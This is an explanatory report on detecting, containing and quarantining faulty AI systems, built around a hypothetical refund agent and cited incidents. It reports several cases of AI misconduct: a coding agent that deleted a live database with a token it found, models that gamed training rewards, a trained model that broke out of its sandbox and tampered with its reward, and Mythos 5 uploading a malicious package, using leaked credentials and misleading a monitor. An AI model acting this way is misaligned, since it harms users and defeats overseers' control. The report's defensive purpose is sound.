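A fault that affects only a small share of requests can stay hidden for weeks. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models. On 5 August 2025, about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests began going to servers configured for much longer inputs, which degraded the answers. Updates on 25 and 26 August introduced two more faults. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the other sometimes excluded the most probable next word. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the routing fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

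Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not tell these complaints from the normal variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late August. It gives several reasons for the delay:

- Its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake.
- Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback.
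- The faults had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other.
- Staff had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, they did not immediately suspect that day's traffic change.

The last problem looks the easiest to fix, since a dated list of changes next to a graph of complaints would have helped. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous testing on live systems, but much the same thing happened the following spring.

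In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about its coding tool to three changes. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to write shorter answers. The complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation, and neither staff use nor tests reproduced the problems at first. The bug had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test. Anthropic credits users who sent specific examples with making it possible to find the faults.

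In October 2025, OpenAI investigated public reports that the quality of its coding agent, Codex, was declining, even though the company's own figures looked normal (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*). The Codex team improved the feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to a particular conversation and the hardware that had handled it. The team was soon sorting more than 100 issues a day. It found several small problems but no single large one. One of them, a bug in under 0.25% of sessions, could make the agent switch languages mid-sentence.

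The team also missed a fault that an outside developer, johnzfitch, later found. *Ghost in the Codex Machine* reports that a version of Codex released on 1 October 2025 discarded settings that other programs use to find fast numerical software. Many of those programs still worked, but slowly, and Codex removed the settings before most of its logging had started. The developer reported the fault on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI accepted a repair the next day. This is the developer's own account, but OpenAI credited the developer in its release notes and confirmed that some tasks had become at least ten times slower.

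### Records that must already exist

Staff cannot recreate a missing record after the event, least of all for an agent that may act differently on the same request. Telemetry, the automatic record of what a system does, therefore has to be running before anyone suspects a problem. The retailer needs at least these records:

| Record | What the retailer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Prompt and retrieved documents | What information the agent had when it chose an account |
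| Output | What message the customer received |
| Tool calls, with their inputs and results | Which account number went to the payment tool, and whether the payment succeeded |
| Version of the model, instructions, tools and memory | Whether the wrong refunds began with an update |
| Session identifier | Which conversation a complaint belongs to |
| Instance and server | Whether the fault affects all 40 instances or only one |
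| Log of changes and approvals | What else changed that day, and who approved it |

Suppose a customer complains about a missing $80. Staff use the session identifier to find the conversation, and the tool call shows which account received the money. They need both the prompt and the tool call to locate the fault. If the prompt contained the right account number and the tool call contained a different one, the fault lies in the agent. If the prompt contained the wrong number, staff should look at the customer database.

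Sidhu and colleagues also recommend preserving organisational context, such as design changes after launch and the channels people use to escalate problems. They warn that existing memory systems for agents may not support an investigation well enough, and that logs of user data raise privacy concerns. One compromise is to restrict access to conversations by default and let customers share theirs when they complain.

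### From single flags to an alarm

Suppose the retailer has a monitor that checks every refund and flags 90% of the wrong ones and 1% of the correct ones. On a normal day, most of the refunds it flags are correct, because correct refunds are so much more common than wrong ones.

| | Normal day | During the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds | 3 | 120 |
| Flags on wrong refunds | 2.7 | 108 |
| Flags on correct refunds | 60 | 59 |
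| Total flags | about 63 | about 167 |
| Share of flags that are real | about 4% | about 65% |

An employee who spent five minutes on each of the 63 flags would need more than five hours a day and would find fewer than three wrong refunds. Staff would soon start closing flags without much thought, and on a normal day about 96% of those closures would be correct.

The number of flags is much more informative than any single flag. On normal days, chance typically moves the total by about eight in either direction. A total of 167 would be extraordinary, so the retailer can set an alarm on the count. The table below compares four rules for a fault that starts at midnight, assuming requests arrive evenly and flags occur independently.

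| Alarm rule | False alarms | Average time to detect the fault | Money misdirected by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 flags since midnight | 1 in four years | 13 hours | $5,200 |
| 70 flags since midnight | 70 a year | 10 hours | $4,000 |
| 8 flags within an hour | 47 a year | 2.5 hours | $1,000 |
| 6 flags within an hour | 436 a year | 1.4 hours | $600 |

Lowering the daily threshold from 90 to 70 speeds up detection by about three hours but causes a false alarm on one normal day in five. Counting by the hour is a better way to detect problems sooner, though a threshold of six would cause more than one false alarm a day. Chen and colleagues describe the same trade-off at Microsoft, where one monitor raises an incident if more than 4% of calls to a service fail within 60 minutes. A lower threshold or a shorter period would make the monitor more sensitive but could cause more false alarms.

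The retailer could also make the monitor more sensitive. If it flagged 95% of wrong refunds but also 3% of correct ones, it would raise about 183 flags on a normal day. The extra 120 flags a day would catch only one more wrong refund a week.

A count across the whole service can miss a fault in one part of it, as Anthropic's misrouted requests suggest. If only one of the retailer's 40 instances had the refund fault, the daily total would rise from about 63 flags to 65, which nobody would notice. Over a week, that instance would have about 29 flags, compared with about 11 for a normal one. The retailer can see the difference only if it records which instance each flag came from.

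All these rules assume that the monitor can recognise the new kind of mistake. If it caught only 10% of the wrong refunds during the fault, it would raise about 71 flags a day, which is within the normal range. The retailer would then depend on complaints, and customers may wait several days for their money before they complain. The retailer should count complaints the same way it counts flags.

### Triage and severity

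Triage means sorting reports by whether they are genuine, which of them belong together, how serious they are and who should handle them. When an alarm goes off at the retailer, the duty manager can have staff trace ten recently flagged refunds, which takes about 50 minutes. On a normal day, there is less than a 1% chance that three or more of the ten are wrong. If all ten were flagged during the fault, that chance is over 99%.

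Reports also have to reach the right team. Chen and colleagues found that 9.3% of the incidents detected by monitors went to the wrong team at first, compared with 14.3% of the generative AI incidents reported by people. An automated alert often identifies the failing service, but a customer waiting for a payment knows only that it has not arrived. A complaint form that automatically attaches the order number and session identifier would help staff send the report to the right team.

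Sidhu and colleagues note that there is no standard classification of AI incidents, so organisations have to write their own severity scales. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests considering how far the harm could spread, how it affects customers and whether regulators may be concerned. The retailer might use three levels:

- Low: isolated wrong refunds at the usual rate, which staff can correct the same day.
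- Medium: wrong refunds above the usual rate, but the payments have stopped and the retailer can repay every customer.
- High: the harm is continuing or could spread, or the retailer cannot put it right.

By this scale, the refund fault is high severity until somebody stops the payments. The possible spread matters because early numbers can be misleading. Anthropic's routing fault affected 0.8% of requests at first, and then one routine change made it far worse. The duty manager should therefore treat the severity rating as provisional and revise it as evidence arrives. A low rating also needs a deadline, since low-severity incidents took the longest to resolve in the Microsoft data.

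### Declaring early or waiting for confirmation

Declaring an incident puts one person in charge and starts the time limits for containment. In the Coalition for Secure AI's example roles, an AI engineer declares the incident and the incident commander is accountable for the declaration. This is awkward if nobody becomes commander until an incident exists. The retailer avoids this by letting the duty manager declare the incident and name the commander. Anyone may report a suspicion, and the duty manager can declare an incident without permission from the team that built the agent, which has the most reason to hope for an innocent explanation.

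The duty manager could declare an incident on the first alarm or wait for more evidence. Suppose a needless declaration costs $600 in staff time and delayed refunds, while waiting a day costs $9,600 if the fault is real. Declaring immediately is cheaper on average if the chance of a real fault is above about 6%, which is 600 / (600 + 9,600).

If the retailer has one such fault a year and uses the rule of eight flags within an hour, only one alarm in 48, or about 2%, is real. An alarm alone therefore justifies suspicion but not a declaration. If staff then find three or more wrong refunds among the ten they trace, the chance of a real fault rises above 70%. At that point the duty manager should declare an incident, even though nobody knows the cause.

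Waiting to declare an incident makes more sense when a false declaration would cause serious disruption, such as a hospital having to stop using a diagnostic tool. Frequent false declarations can also teach people to respond slowly. But waiting for proof of the cause is rarely sensible, because finding it can take weeks.

Public notices show a similar difference in timing. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a status notice from 27 October, announced an investigation into "a potential issue" while the company was still checking how it affected users. On 9 September, five weeks after the Sonnet 4 routing fault began, Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) quoted an Anthropic notice that described the fault as already fixed. However, a public notice is not an internal declaration, and Anthropic had been investigating since late August.

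### Signs that detection is failing

Organisations can often spot weak detection before a large incident exposes it. One sign is a log of alerts that staff closed one by one, each with a reasonable explanation. At the retailer, an employee could close all 167 flags during the fault because each looks like the previous week's false alarms. Regularly searching closed alerts for a shared version, instance or type of error would reveal the pattern. Missed warnings also came before OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

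Alerts without an owner are another bad sign. A complaint about a refund can pass from customer support to the payments team to the engineers without anyone having to decide whether it is an incident. Sidhu and colleagues point out that no single organisation can see every sign of harm, so the risk is greater when other companies are involved. The retailer can test for this by picking an old complaint and asking who had to decide, and by when.

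Severity ratings may also come to depend on publicity. Public complaints are useful evidence, and OpenAI was right to investigate Codex because of them. But people post about a fault only if they notice it, and some customers never check whether a refund arrived. If one wrong refund to a well-known customer gets a higher rating than 120 a day to everyone else, the scale no longer measures harm. The retailer can check for this by comparing the severity ratings of past incidents with how much money customers lost in each.

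## Containing the harm without destroying the evidence

Once the retailer has declared an incident, the incident commander has an hour to stop the payments. Several measures would stop some or all of the payments. They differ in how much service customers lose, and some erase evidence that engineers will need to find the fault.

### From a stricter filter to a full shutdown

The table lists seven measures for the refund agent, roughly from mildest to strongest.

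| Measure | What it stops | What keeps running | What service it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter filter | Refunds that fit a known pattern, such as payment to an account that did not pay for the order | All other refunds, including wrong ones outside the pattern | Some legitimate refunds, such as those to a replacement card |
| Rate limit | Refunds above a set number per hour | The same fault at a slower pace | Longer waits for everyone |
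| Human approval | Wrong refunds that the approver notices | The agent's work up to the point of payment | Staff time and slower refunds |
| Disabling the payment tool | Every payment through that tool | Conversations, order searches and other tools | All automatic refunds |
| Revoking credentials | Every new payment that relies on them, by any route | Work that needs no credentials | Automatic refunds, and any other service that shares the credentials |
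| Return to a known-good version | Faults that arrived with a later version | The full service, with the older version's own faults | Improvements made since then |
| Full shutdown | Everything the agent does | Only payments that have already reached the bank | The whole service |

Disabling a tool closes one route to the payment system, but the agent may have access to a credential that works by another route. Revoking the credential closes every route that depends on it, but may also break unrelated processes, such as payments to suppliers. The retailer can avoid that by giving the agent its own credentials from the start.

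*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives the fullest account of these choices for AI developers. It is for companies that offer frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, through an interface the company controls. A developer can restrict particular users, the frequency of use, the model's capabilities or its permitted uses, and the most severe measure is shutdown. It can also combine measures, for example by keeping emergency services connected while everyone else loses access. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for mild measures and a high one for shutdown, because a shutdown can break products that other companies have built on the model.

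Shutdown can refer to several actions that have very different effects on evidence. A developer can withdraw a model from the market, cut the power to the machines that run it, or decommission it, which may mean destroying the model and its data. Withdrawal leaves everything available for study. Cutting the power erases whatever existed only in the running machines, and decommissioning can leave investigators with nothing to examine.

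Responders can use a narrow containment measure only if somebody has already prepared it. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from that model and a related one, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

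Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter that detects requests of the reported kind and sends them to an older model. Anthropic says the filter blocks the reported method in more than 99% of test cases. Anthropic also argued that other leading models could do the same things and that the finding was narrow, so it is debatable whether the original order was proportionate. According to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*, Anthropic warned that the filter might flag legitimate coding tasks. One benchmark group reported that Fable 5's debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9 and blamed the filter, but nobody has independently verified that result.

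### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, more sycophantic. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. OpenAI says this quickly reduced much of the harm, but gives no measurements. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

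OpenAI announced the withdrawal in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) dates to 29 April. By then the company had contained the problem, but it was still testing lasting fixes and did not yet have a full explanation.

The rollback worked because the fault was new and a usable earlier version existed. But the update had combined several changes, including some intended to improve the use of memory and fresher data, and the rollback removed those too. OpenAI described the restored version only as "more balanced", and its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so a known-good version may still have the fault to a lesser degree.

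The retailer's fault also appeared after an update. The commander should switch off the payment tool before rolling back to the earlier version, because if the tool stayed on during a rollback that took a day, the faulty agent would misdirect another $9,600.

### How the choice depends on the system

A plain chatbot does harm through the text it produces, so responders have no payments to block or permissions to revoke. They can filter its answers, change its instructions or replace the model. The Coalition for Secure AI also suggests lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. This may help against occasional strange answers, but it would do little against sycophancy if flattery had become the model's most likely response.

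A chatbot with memory can carry a fault from one conversation to the next, and replacing the model does not clear that memory. The coalition's measures include isolating sessions, resetting the memory and purging past conversations. Isolation is the better first step, because a purge deletes both the evidence and everything the user wanted the system to remember. Responders can disconnect the memory, keep a copy of it and let the chatbot run without memory.

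Other systems retrieve documents before they answer. If the retailer's help assistant keeps quoting an old returns policy, staff can remove that document from the search index and leave everything else running. This disrupts service very little if they know which document is responsible. If they don't, they may have to disconnect a whole collection, and the assistant will then probably answer fewer questions or give unsupported answers.

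Filtering messages is nearly useless for an agent that acts through tools, because the agent can send a polite and accurate message while paying the wrong account. The coalition recommends disabling tools, tightening authorisation and cutting permissions to the minimum. The retailer's agent could then still answer questions and prepare refunds, but not pay them. An agent that also has a memory and retrieves documents may need all of these measures, since a wrong account number could come from its tools, its memory or the documents.

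### When a halt is worth its cost

The faulty refund agent costs $400 an hour. Suppose that halting automatic refunds costs $125 an hour in staff time and delays, or 50 cents for each of the 250 requests that arrive. The retailer pays the $125 whether or not the fault is real. If *p* is the probability of a real fault, leaving the agent alone costs 400 × *p* dollars an hour on average, so halting is cheaper when

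400 × *p* > 125, or *p* > 31.25%.

The commander therefore doesn't need proof, or even a probability above 50%. The duty manager declared the incident at a probability above 70%, which is easily enough. This holds even if the cost estimate is fairly far off. If a halt really cost $200 an hour, the threshold would be 50%, which is still below 70%.

The threshold for halting is higher than the 6% that justified declaring an incident, because a day's halt costs $3,000 and a needless declaration costs $600. Between the two thresholds, the retailer can declare an incident and take a milder measure, such as having an employee compare every account number with the order before approving payment. She would have about 14 seconds for each refund, so suppose she catches 80% of the wrong ones and the checks cost $75 an hour.

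| Choice | Hourly cost of a false alarm | Hourly cost of a real fault | Average at 40% probability | Average at 70% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the agent running | $0 | $400 | $160 | $280 |
| Human approval | $75 | $155 | $107 | $131 |
| Halt automatic refunds | $125 | $125 | $125 | $125 |

Requiring human approval is the cheapest choice between about 23% and 62.5%. Below that range the retailer should leave the agent running and keep investigating, and above it halting the agent is better.

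In this example, a simple rate limit always costs at least as much as letting the system run or halting it, whichever is cheaper. If the retailer halves the number of refunds, it halves the harm but also bears half the cost of a halt, so the total is exactly midway between the two. Rate limits are more useful when a sudden burst of actions could do damage that a slow trickle could not, or when staff can properly check only a small number of actions.

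Reversible harm raises the threshold. If banks return half of the misdirected money, the fault costs $200 an hour, and halting saves money on average only if the probability that the fault is real is above 62.5%. Irreversible or very large harm lowers the threshold, often by a lot. Suppose a real fault also has a 1% chance each hour of making the agent delete customer records worth $1 million. That raises the average hourly harm from the original $400 to $10,400, and the threshold falls to 125 / 10,400, or about 1.2%.

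Even this may be too high for a loss the company could not survive, because taking an average counts a small chance of bankruptcy like any other expense. Waiting for better evidence is also riskier when the harm is permanent. The retailer can end an unnecessary halt after an hour, but it may never recover deleted records.

But O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries a shutdown could kill people. They advise developers to agree with their customers in advance on fallbacks, such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators. Fallbacks also make it worthwhile to act earlier. If the retailer trained enough staff to cut the cost of a halt to $50 an hour, the threshold would fall from 31% to 12.5%.

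Someone also needs the authority to act. In the Coalition for Secure AI's example roles, an engineer takes the model offline and the incident commander is accountable for that action. O'Brien and colleagues point to Toyota's production lines, which any worker could pause by pulling a cord. In one of their invented scenarios, a security team finds a dangerous fault while the senior executives are asleep, and the team leader shuts the model down without waiting for permission. The retailer's rule that anyone on duty may restrict a system follows the same idea.

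### When a person is too slow

These calculations take time, and PocketOS, which makes software for running car-rental businesses, had almost none. A coding agent from Cursor, reportedly running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it deleted PocketOS's live database and backups at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the incident to 24 April 2026.

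The AI Incident Database holds a press report on founder Jer Crane's account that puts the deletion at nine seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) repeats the figure in a machine-written summary and adds that the outage lasted 30 hours.

Railway's own account is a better source for what happened, though it does not mention the nine seconds. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the agent found a stored access token on the user's machine that gave access to everything in the account. The agent used the token to send a single deletion command through Railway's API, and Railway carried it out immediately. If somebody had deleted the same data through the website, Railway would have waited 48 hours before erasing it.

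Early reports described a serious data loss, but Abdelwahab says Railway has since recovered the database and the customer has all its data back. The backups had only looked unavailable. Railway now also applies the 48-hour delay to deletions made by programs.

No responder could have noticed the deletion, understood it and revoked the token in nine seconds. In the same time, the refund agent would misdirect about one dollar on average. A person could have prevented the deletion by rejecting the command beforehand. But the agent sent the command directly to Railway, so an approval step inside its usual tools might not have helped, and the deletion itself had to require approval.

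The delay is probably the more useful safeguard, because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising a bad command in advance. It gives the customer two days to undo a mistake. A token with access to a single project would also have limited the damage.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend automatic measures where people would act too late, such as a filter that blocks dangerous instructions before they reach the user. Abdelwahab adds that an agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going and may make things worse while trying to fix it. He offers no data for this, but the risk is a good reason not to ask the refund agent to recover the money it misdirected.

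### What to copy, and when to stop first

The retailer's ordinary logs already exist outside the agent. Each containment measure can change the state of the running system, so that state is the evidence most at risk.

| Copy | What it can show in the refund case | What may erase it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and context, meaning everything the model had in front of it | Whether the right account number was there | Restarting the instance |
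| Memory | Whether the agent had confused two customers earlier | A reset, or simply more conversations |
| Tool inventory | Which tools the agent could use, and how their descriptions explained them | Disabling or updating a tool |
| Delegated authority | Whose permissions the agent used, and up to what amount | Revoking credentials |
| Configuration | Which model, instructions and settings were running | A return to an earlier version |

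Responders should usually save prompts and context first, because these may exist only in a running instance. Memory should be next if the agent is still adding to it. Listing the agent's tools and permissions takes seconds and should happen before anyone changes them. Copying the model itself can wait if the supplier keeps the exact version.

The Coalition for Secure AI advises responders to make forensic copies before containment and to record every containment action. Without that record, an investigator who finds a missing permission can't tell whether it was part of the fault or part of the response.

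Copying the evidence before containing the harm makes sense if it takes seconds, but not if harm is continuing and the copies take an hour. Staff can often avoid this choice. The retailer can block the agent's payments at the payment service, which leaves all 40 instances running with their context and memory intact. Staff should also stop new conversations from reaching the instances, so that the memory doesn't change. They can then take as long as they need to copy the instances before moving the suspect ones into quarantine.

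If the only available way to stop the system would destroy evidence, the commander has to compare the harm during copying with the value of the copies. Suppose copying takes half an hour, the chance of a real fault is 70%, and a real fault causes $400 of harm an hour. The delay then costs an average of 0.7 × $400 × 0.5, or $140. If losing the evidence would prolong the halt by a day, at a cost of $3,000, the commander should make the copies first.

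If the agent might also destroy the customer records, the same half hour costs about $3,640 on average, and the commander should stop the agent immediately. This calculation should not be used to weigh people's safety. If somebody could be injured while staff make copies, the staff should stop the system and preserve whatever remains. The law may also limit how much a company can alter a system before informing the authorities.

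The commander still has to check that the stop worked. A switch that shows "off" is weak evidence, because a payment may still be queued or another instance may have started automatically. Staff should try a small test refund from the suspect version to an account the retailer owns, then watch the bank's record for unexplained payments. If money is still leaving, the incident stays in the "declared" state.

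### Models beyond the developer's control

The measures of O'Brien and colleagues work only while the developer controls access to the model. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it, other people can keep using their copies whatever the company decides. Harmful output is also hard to recall. Closing a user's account may prevent that user from getting another dangerous design, but it cannot contain one the user has already circulated.

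Commercial pressure also limits containment. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, before many other products depended on them. O'Brien and colleagues expect companies to hesitate more when a shutdown would break their customers' products and send those customers to competitors. They suggest that contracts should permit emergency restrictions, so that developers are not pushed to restore a dangerous model because they promised uninterrupted service.

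*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) considers a far more extreme situation, in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control. It separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. The refund fault is neither, because the retailer can switch off the payments at any time.

In the extremely costly cases, responders would target what the systems need to run, such as data centres, networks and power. If the loss of control is accidental, for example because many systems interact faster than people can supervise them, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers. These are automatic interruptions prepared in advance, like the rules that halt stock trading during a crash. If a system is actively working against human control, he recommends deliberate escalation, in which each stronger step needs higher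 authority and stays in force until somebody has verified that the threat is gone.

He chooses among these steps much as the retailer does, but on a much larger scale. The damage that justifies a measure should be roughly as large as the damage the measure would do. Isolating one data centre can be reasonable on modest evidence. Shutting down power and communications across whole countries could cut billions of people off from food, water and medical care, so he would require extremely high confidence and approval from the highest political authority. He generally advises against automatic triggers for such shutdowns, because a false alarm would itself cause a catastrophe.

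A response plan is useless if control can't be regained, so Gruetzemacher turns to resilience, meaning preparation that prevents such situations. One example is keeping a physical means of shutting down energy supplies in human hands. He also wants societies to have secure supplies of food and medicine so that they can survive their own emergency measures, because leaders are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they expect people to get through it. As with the retailer's fallback, a less disruptive shutdown can be justified on weaker evidence.

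The framework is conceptual and untested. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the boundaries between his severity levels are unclear, and he leaves out detection and verification, which responders would need to be confident enough to use his strongest measures. It may also be hard to tell during an emergency whether regaining control is impossible or only extremely costly. Responders would probably have to try containment either way.

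## Quarantining agents, models, memory and data

Once the payments have stopped, the retailer still has 40 suspect instances, a suspect version and a memory that may contain wrong account numbers. Containment is an action, and here it took less than an hour. Quarantine is a status that can last for weeks, so the incident record needs five details about it:

- the entry condition, which is the evidence that justified isolating the system;
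- the permitted activity, such as running the agent on copies of old requests with no access to payments;
- the owner, a named person who answers for the system while it is isolated;
- the expiry date, by which somebody has to decide what happens next;
- the exit decision, meaning who may release or retire the system and on what evidence.

Without these details, the agent is merely switched off. The owner's authority to leave things as they are ends on the expiry date. If that date passes without a decision, the agent stays isolated and the service owner takes over the case.

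Three other conditions are easy to confuse with quarantine.

| Condition | What the agent may do | What happens to the evidence | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced permissions | Work within tighter limits | It changes as the agent works | Somebody restores or further reduces the permissions |
| Suspension | Nothing for now | It may survive, but nobody has to protect it | Whoever paused the agent starts it again |
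| Quarantine | Only what the record permits | The owner keeps it intact | Somebody else releases or retires the agent |
| Retirement | Nothing | The retailer keeps the records | It is permanent |

Suspension is the closest to quarantine, but it doesn't imply that anyone suspects a problem. For example, an engineer who pauses an agent for maintenance can restart it without asking anyone.

### Choosing what to isolate

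Each of the 40 instances makes 150 refund decisions a day, and during the fault it gets about three of them wrong. If the fault is in the version that all the instances run and staff isolate only one instance, wrong decisions fall from about 120 a day to about 117, provided that employees take over the isolated instance's 150 requests. If the hosting software instead spreads those requests over the other 39 instances, the agent still makes 6,000 decisions a day and still gets about 120 wrong.

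Isolating one instance is right if only that instance is faulty, perhaps because of a damaged local setting. That instance would then make about three wrong refunds a day and the other 39 about three combined, so isolating it would halve the total.

Staff may have to decide whether to isolate the other 39 instances before they know how the mistakes are spread across the instances. Having employees handle one instance's requests costs $75 a day, at 50 cents a request, while a faulty instance misdirects $240 a day. Isolating the other 39 is therefore cheaper on average if the chance that they share the fault is above 31%, the same threshold as for halting the whole service. An update just before the fault would usually be enough to justify isolating them.

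Quarantining a version also means blocking every way it could restart. Staff have to remove it from the store that the hosting software uses for new instances, and keep a copy elsewhere. If an outside supplier runs the underlying model, the retailer can isolate its own instructions and settings but has to ask the supplier to keep that exact model available for study.

Restoring last month's version of the agent doesn't change the shared memory. If the agent has saved a note wrongly saying that two customers with similar names are the same person, the old version will read it and may make the same mistake. Staff can quarantine the current memory and give the old version a copy from before the update, but this loses some legitimate notes. Isolating only the suspect notes would save more, but the retailer would need to know which version wrote each note and which later notes drew on it.

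Removing an outdated returns policy from a document store's search index may not be enough. Staff also need to find any other copies and stop any nightly job that rebuilds the index from the original files, because that job would restore the document.

Training data is harder to isolate because a model may already have learned from it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in some reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks where a model earns rewards, the model could collect the reward without doing the task. In April 2026, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for this and other problems, including broken tasks and bad settings, and reinstated the flagged environments only after repair. Human reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings as false positives,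 which kept flawed environments in training for longer.

Removing a training environment does not remove what the model learned there. In February, after signs that a model called Mythos Preview was gaming its rewards, Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a saved copy that predated the behaviour. A company can do this only if it knows which data went into which copy; otherwise it has to treat every later version as suspect.

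Keeping flawed material also makes it possible to study its effects. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable, which would have been impossible if it had deleted them all. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Flawed environments were concentrated in this training, so the result doesn't show how much harm a few of them would do in an ordinary mix.

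Credentials are an exception to the usual choice between release and retirement. If an outsider may have copied a password or access token, no test can rule out a copy, so the company should retire it and issue another. The refund agent's credential has not leaked, so the retailer can disable it and restore it later.

Outputs that have reached other systems are the hardest to isolate. During a cybersecurity evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Anthropic reports that 15 systems installed the package, and that the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security vendor's database. Quarantining the model would have stopped further attacks but would not have removed the package from those systems.

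The retailer's outputs include payments, confirmation messages and entries in the customer database. If the fault ran for two and a half hours, the agent made 625 decisions, of which about 12 were wrong. The retailer can mark all 625 entries as suspect without deleting any. Without these marks, for example, a fraud-screening program that treats repeated refunds to one account as a warning sign might block a stranger whose only involvement was receiving somebody else's money.

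### The Agent Status Protocol

Other programs may keep sending work to a quarantined agent unless they are notified. The Agent Status Protocol, an October 2026 draft by Gosmar and colleagues, proposes a common format for such notices. Agents send short messages about their condition to a status server, which immediately passes each change to dashboards and other programs.

The protocol describes an agent along five independent dimensions. Lifecycle covers whether it is running, health covers how well it is running, and task gives the progress of each job. Floor shows whether it has the right to speak in a conversation between agents. Governance records restrictions and has five possible values:

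- "normal" means that there is no restriction;
- "sandboxed" means that the agent works with reduced permissions;
- "quarantined" means isolation after unusual behaviour;
- "policy-violation" means that the agent attempted something forbidden;
- "under-review" means suspension until an operator has examined the case.

Because the dimensions are independent, the refund agent could be online, healthy and quarantined. The governance values are less consistent, because "policy-violation" describes something the agent did, while the others describe its current restrictions. An agent can have only one governance value at a time.

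Gosmar and colleagues give an example of how an agent that writes summaries could be quarantined. A sentinel agent, which monitors messages between other agents, flags the summarizer as possibly having read malicious instructions. It sets the summarizer's status to "under-review" and attaches a reason code and a confidence of 0.92. A coordinator agent checks this alert against other sentinels' alerts and the summarizer's health and tasks, and may query the summarizer directly. It then changes the status to "quarantined" or "sandboxed", or back to "normal" if the alert was unfounded.

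An order of authority prevents the writer from undoing this. Operators rank above guardrails (components that screen an agent's behaviour), which rank above the agent's own reports. Only a component ranked at least as high as the one that set a restriction can clear it. The server also has to record who set each governance state and which credential they used, so an investigator can trace the quarantine and the release.

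These rules block self-release, but they allow some releases that the retailer would not want. Equal rank is enough to lift a restriction, so one guardrail can lift another's. An "operator" can also be software acting on a person's behalf, so an AI coordinator can lift a quarantine without asking anyone. The retailer would need to add its own rule that only a named person may lift a quarantine.

The protocol is a proposal that no standards body has endorsed. It reports status but doesn't enforce isolation, so other components have to act on the report. The program that manages the conversation revokes the agent's permission to speak, and the orchestrator, which distributes work, stops sending it tasks. If the refund agent still has a working payment credential, it can keep making payments while every dashboard shows it as quarantined.

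It also has states only for agents, not for model versions, memories or datasets, and it sets no expiry date or exit criteria for quarantine. If each of the retailer's 40 instances registers as a separate agent, a replacement started from the faulty version could register under a new name with no restrictions.

One combination of rules could hide a quarantine. An operator may revoke the credential that a quarantined agent uses to send its reports, in case those reports are false. The server then stops receiving reports and marks the agent unreachable. After a recommended 24 hours without reports, the server may treat the agent as offline and discard its live state. The history should still contain the quarantine, but anyone who checks only the dashboard might miss it. The retailer should exempt quarantined agents from that clean-up.

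*Faramesh* (2026) covers the enforcement that the protocol leaves out. Its software evaluates each action an agent proposes and permits, defers or denies it. If a failure prevents the software from producing a valid decision record, it denies the action. The retailer could place a check like this in front of its payment service to refuse every action from a quarantined agent or version.

### Leaving quarantine

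At the retailer, only the service owner may lift a quarantine, and only on new evidence. The passage of time alone does not count as evidence. A clean record during quarantine does not count either, because a faulty agent cannot misdirect refunds while it is cut off from the payment service.

New evidence usually takes one of two forms. Staff may find that the cause was elsewhere, such as wrong account numbers in the customer database. They can then release the agent once they have ruled out a second fault. Or engineers may produce a repaired version that passes its tests. They then put that version into service and keep the faulty one in quarantine until nobody needs to study it, after which they retire it.

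Reviewers should give little weight to the agent's own explanation. Anthropic checked whether new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run would have caught its incidents. The monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model repeatedly claimed to be in a simulation and the monitor, like the model, treated the claim as true. A reviewer at the retailer should therefore start with the payment log and read the agent's account afterwards.

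Somebody has to decide what happens to the agent's waiting tasks on the day the quarantine begins. If the agent issues refunds, employees or an older version of the agent can take over the ones it had not started. Before anyone retries a half-finished refund, somebody has to check with the bank, because the agent may have sent the money without recording it, and a second attempt would then pay the customer twice.

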